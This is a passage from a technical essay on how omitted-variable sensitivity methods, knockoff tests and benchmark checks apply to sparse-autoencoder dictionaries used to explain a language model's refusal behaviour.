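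When no specific rival explanation is available, researchers can compare a hidden variable with a measured one. Attackers in Darfur had little information about individual villagers but singled out women, so a hidden trait probably predicts injury less well than gender does. In *sensemakr*, a guide to their software, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett explain how to turn such a judgement into a bound on the bias. They warn that assuming the hidden variable explains the same shares of variance as the measured one can greatly understate the bias.

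With dictionaries, frequency provides another yardstick. Suppose a concept is present in a fraction $q$ of inputs and a unit is active on a larger fraction $p$, and both are simply on or off. The concept can then explain at most

$$\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}$$

of the variance in the unit's activation. For a concept present in one input in 1,000 and a unit active on one in ten, this is 0.9%. With the other numbers from the refusal example, such a concept could shift the weapon coefficient by at most 0.25, even if it explained all the remaining variation in the score. If small dictionaries mostly omit rare concepts, as Peng and colleagues argue, no single omission can then do much damage to a common unit.

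But thousands of rare concepts can be missing at once, and their shares can add up. The other included units also matter, because $R_u^2$ is a share of the variance that they don't explain. Guo and colleagues' estimates imply that other units often predict about 99% of the variance in how far the activation points along a given unit. If the same were true of the unit's activation, a missing concept that explained 0.9% of the original variance could explain 90% of the remaining 1%.

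### Flexible models and several missing concepts

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended the analysis to models of almost any shape, including ones fitted by machine learning. As in the linear case, they compare a long model, which includes the omitted variables, with a short one that leaves them out. The bias is

$$\rho \cdot C_Y \cdot C_D \cdot S ,$$

where $S$ can be estimated from the data. $C_Y$ measures how much the omitted variables would improve the prediction of the outcome, and $C_D$ does the same for the variable of interest (more precisely, for the weights used to estimate its effect). In the linear case, their squares are $R_y^2$ and $R_u^2/(1-R_u^2)$. The remaining factor, $\rho$, is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the two places.

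An omitted variable can explain much of both the treatment and the outcome and still cause no bias if $\rho$ is zero. In Chernozhukov and colleagues' example, a hidden variable $U$ is normally distributed around zero, the treatment equals $U^2$, and $U$ itself adds to the outcome. $U$ determines the treatment exactly and explains all the outcome's remaining variation, but $U$ and $U^2$ are uncorrelated, so omitting $U$ causes no bias.

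The same factor, $\rho$, shows how far the effects of several omitted concepts cancel. In the version of the refusal example where asking for fiction lowers the score, intent and fiction together explain 27% of the variance in weapon mentions and all of the remaining variation in the score. The worst-case bias is 1.91, but the actual bias is 0.25 because the two effects have opposite signs and $\rho$ is only 0.13. Cinelli and colleagues note that a group of omitted variables can cause no more bias than a single omitted variable with the same combined strength. A researcher therefore doesn't need to guess how many concepts are missing, but the resulting bound can be far too pessimistic.

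*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) gives a real example in which $\rho$ matters. One measured variable had an influence well above the robustness value, so a hidden variable of similar influence could plausibly have erased the estimated effect. But the measured variable's $\rho$ was well below 0.5, and a hidden variable with a $\rho$ of 0.1 would cause far less bias.

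Flexibility makes the analysis more widely applicable but does not reduce the bias. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, when the effects of included and omitted variables add up, a network trained without the omitted variables absorbs whatever part of their effect its inputs can predict. In simulations, the bias remained as the training set grew.

### What a moving coefficient shows

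Researchers often add control variables and treat a coefficient that barely moves as robust. Emily Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, pointed out that this is weak evidence if the controls explain little of the outcome. Suppose the coefficient is $b_0$ without controls and $b_1$ with them, and the regression explains shares $R_0$ and $R_1$ of the outcome's variance. In a simplified form of Oster's method, the corrected coefficient is

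$$b^* = b_1 - \delta\,(b_0 - b_1)\,\frac{R_{\max} - R_1}{R_1 - R_0} .$$

$R_{\max}$ is the share of the outcome's variance that a regression with every relevant variable would explain. $\delta$ is how strongly the missing variables are related to the variable of interest, compared with how strongly the controls are related to it.

Suppose the controls lower a coefficient from 0.80 to 0.60 and raise the explained share from 10% to 30%. Oster suggested setting $R_{\max}$ to 1.3 times the share already explained, a rule based on results from randomised studies in economics. With $\delta = 1$, this gives a corrected coefficient of 0.51. But a model's score contains no measurement noise, so $R_{\max}$ should be close to 1, and setting it to 1 gives a corrected coefficient of −0.10. Economists often report the value of $\delta$ that would bring the coefficient to zero, which is 6.7 under Oster's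 rule and 0.86 with $R_{\max} = 1$.

The method assumes that the missing variables would move the coefficient in the same direction as the controls did. This assumption fails in the refusal example with fiction. Adding fiction raises the weapon coefficient from 0.25 to 1.05, and with $R_{\max} = 1$ Oster's formula extrapolates to about 2.8, although the true effect is zero. So Clarke's warning about adding only some of the missing variables also applies to extrapolation.

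Jonah Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, showed how to divide a coefficient's movement among the variables that caused it. If $\gamma_k$ is the coefficient of added variable $k$ in the long regression, and $G_{ik}$ its allocation coefficient for variable $i$, then

$$b_i^{\text{short}} - b_i^{\text{long}} = \sum_k G_{ik}\,\gamma_k .$$

Gelbach's division applies the omitted-variable formula to variables that the researcher now has. The credit it gives each variable doesn't depend on the order in which the variables are added. People often add variables one at a time and credit each with the change that follows, but that credit does depend on the order when the added variables are correlated. For intent and fiction, Gelbach's division gives 1.05 and −0.80, two large biases that partly cancel to leave a net movement of 0.25.

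### A wider dictionary as the long regression

Gelbach's method suggests a use for the wide dictionaries that already exist. A researcher who has explained a behaviour with a small dictionary can treat the units of a wider one as the missing variables:

1. Record the activations of the small dictionary's units on a large sample of text, and keep them fixed.
2. Choose units from the wider dictionary that contain new information, for instance those that lower the reconstruction error when Leask and colleagues' stitching method adds them.
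3. Fit the decoder by least squares twice, first with the old units alone and then with both sets.
4. Divide the change in each old unit's direction among the new units.

The last step works because the decoder is a regression, so the directions obey the same formula as the coefficients:

$$w_i^{\text{short}} = w_i^{\text{long}} + \sum_k G_{ik}\,w_k .$$

Taking the dot product with the gradient $g$ shows how much of unit $i$'s credit came from each new unit. If a wider dictionary had a clean unit for intent, all of the weapons unit's 1.05 would come from intent ($0.35 \times 3$) and none from the weapons unit itself. Steps 1 to 4 need no labels, so the sample can be millions of tokens instead of a few hundred prompts, and the regression can include all the units together.

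Keeping the old activations fixed matters because a wider dictionary trained from scratch has different units, whose coefficients may change because of splitting or absorption. The new units may also mix concepts. If the unit labelled "intent" partly represented suspicious wording, the division would attribute the effects of both to intent. If old and new units are nearly duplicates, the regression can't separate their effects reliably, so the second step leaves out redundant units.

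### Checks that researchers already use

Chanin and colleagues' hedging degree already covers part of this comparison by measuring how far old units move when training adds new ones. It detects a missing concept only if one of the new units learns to represent it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average similarity between pairs of unit directions to find a suitable L0, but this measure is even less informative about missing concepts. In their experiment with 25 units for 50 concepts, it reached its minimum near the expected L0, although the units were still mixtures. The measure compares the units only with each other. If a missing concept's direction is perpendicular to the others and mixes into a single unit, that unit doesn't become more similar to any other. If it mixes into two units with a share of 0.1 each, the cosine between those units rises by only 0.01.

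Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, propose a way to check whether a dictionary is wide enough. They estimate a treatment's effect from data in which a text's content influences both the treatment and the outcome, using the dictionary's units as control variables. Their procedure keeps only as many units as it needs to predict the treatment, so if it keeps nearly all of them, the dictionary is probably too narrow. This happened with 32 units when the texts had three or more relevant topics, but with 128 units the procedure usually left many out.

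Zhong and colleagues stress that passing this check does not show that the dictionary is wide enough. The check only tests whether the selected units predict the treatment as well as the full set does, so a dictionary with no trace of an important topic could pass easily. They simulated treatments and outcomes for about 62,000 European Union legal texts, so they knew the true effect. Adjusting for the 128 units with one common method removed only about half the bias, and none of the confidence intervals contained the true effect. Matching texts with similar unit activations removed most of the bias, so the first method's remaining bias probably came more from the estimation method than from missing topics. However, matching discarded over 99% of the treated texts.

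Supervised probes can find a specific concept that a researcher suspects is missing from the dictionary. If that concept is harmful intent, the researcher can label requests by whether they show it, estimate its direction from the model's activations, and measure how much of that direction the weapons unit contains. They can also add the probe's output to the regression and see which coefficients change.

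The labelled examples have to be balanced, or the probe will itself mix concepts. In the original sample, 47% of the harmful requests mention a weapon, compared with 7% of the harmless ones. Subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones therefore gives $a_{\text{intent}} + 0.40\,a_{\text{weapon}}$. A unit that represents only weapons would have a cosine of 0.37 with this direction, so it would wrongly appear to represent intent as well. If weapons were equally common in both groups, the weapon component would cancel. Even a perfect probe covers only concepts that someone has thought to label.

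### Testing for false discoveries

With tens of thousands of units, some will correlate with any behaviour by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the units. The copies correlate with one another and with the other units as the originals do, but have no connection to the outcome beyond what the originals carry. A regression includes both, and a unit counts as a discovery only if its coefficient exceeds its copy's by a large enough margin. The number of copies whose coefficients exceed their originals' by the same margin indicates how many discoveries are false.

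Enkhbayar applied the method to a dictionary of 32,768 units for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations among all the units would have taken far more data, so the test covered only the 512 most active, under 2% of the dictionary. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, it selected 129 units, about 13 of which could be expected to be false.

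That guarantee depends on an approximation. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if unit activations followed a normal distribution, but real activations are zero on most inputs. The result also doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the tested units are noise or spurious correlations, because the method limits false discoveries but not the number of real ones it misses.

The definition of a false discovery causes difficulty when concepts are missing. A discovery is false if the unit has no remaining connection to the outcome after accounting for the other tested units. If intent has no unit, the weapons unit still has such a connection, so the test should select it, and that selection would be correct under the definition. The roughly 32,000 untested units are omitted variables in the same sense. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected units need not have any causal effect.

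### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers often choose a dictionary by its scores on SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin examined six SAEBench measures and concluded that two of them should not be used.

Targeted probe perturbation removes the units most important for recognising one category and checks whether recognition of related categories survives. When the test removed 50 units or more, scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal adapts Marks and colleagues' experiment with professors and nurses into a score. On artificial data, a dictionary made of the true concept directions scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. This result doesn't undermine the original experiment, which measured the classifier's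 accuracy directly. However, Chanin and colleagues' case for their weighted nested dictionaries rested partly on measures of these two kinds, so it is now weaker.

The most reliable measure used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification tasks. It distinguished very different dictionaries well but similar ones poorly. On many of the other measures, differences between similar dictionaries were mostly due to the random seed and when in training Chanin took the score.

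Even a reliable benchmark can fail to detect missing concepts. Chanin used the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, again with 4,096 units for 16,384 concepts. Among the 4,096 most common concepts, a concept's classification score correlated at 0.49 to 0.76 with how closely the units matched its true direction. Among the rarer concepts, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.23. Chanin counts this in the benchmark's favour, since a dictionary shouldn't earn credit for concepts it doesn't track. But the test treated a dictionary containing exactly the 4,096 most common directions as perfect. That dictionary scored 1.0 on both measures of true quality while lacking three quarters of the concepts.

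Targeted probe perturbation showed the opposite pattern. At its standard setting, its correlation with true quality was 0.42 for omitted concepts and about zero for included ones. Chanin suspects it detects some mixing between the two groups, but the pattern changed a lot on other artificial data, so the metric can't yet serve as a measure of mixing.

### A concept missing at every width

Suppose a researcher trains dictionaries with 16,000, 65,000 and a million units, and none has a unit for harmful intent. The weapons unit could have an effect of 1.05 in all three. There would then be no change for Gelbach's method to divide among the added units, and a knockoff test would select the weapons unit every time. The researcher would probably call the result robust. But a very rare concept would need a far wider dictionary than any of these, by the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, so trying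 a few more widths would not help much.

Sensitivity analysis still works here because it doesn't require anyone to find the missing concept. Even in the widest dictionary, the reconstruction error would have a large effect on the refusal score, and the bound would show that a missing concept explaining 14% of the weapons unit's variation could erase the finding. The researcher would then know not to rely on the figure of 1.05, even without knowing that the missing concept was intent.

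The bound is uninformative when a missing concept always occurs together with an included one. If every request that mentioned a weapon had harmful intent and no other request did, $R_u^2$ would be 1 and the bound would be infinite. The weapons unit would reproduce intent perfectly, so the reconstruction error would contain no trace of it. No analysis of those requests could separate the two concepts, so the researcher would need requests in which one occurs without the other.
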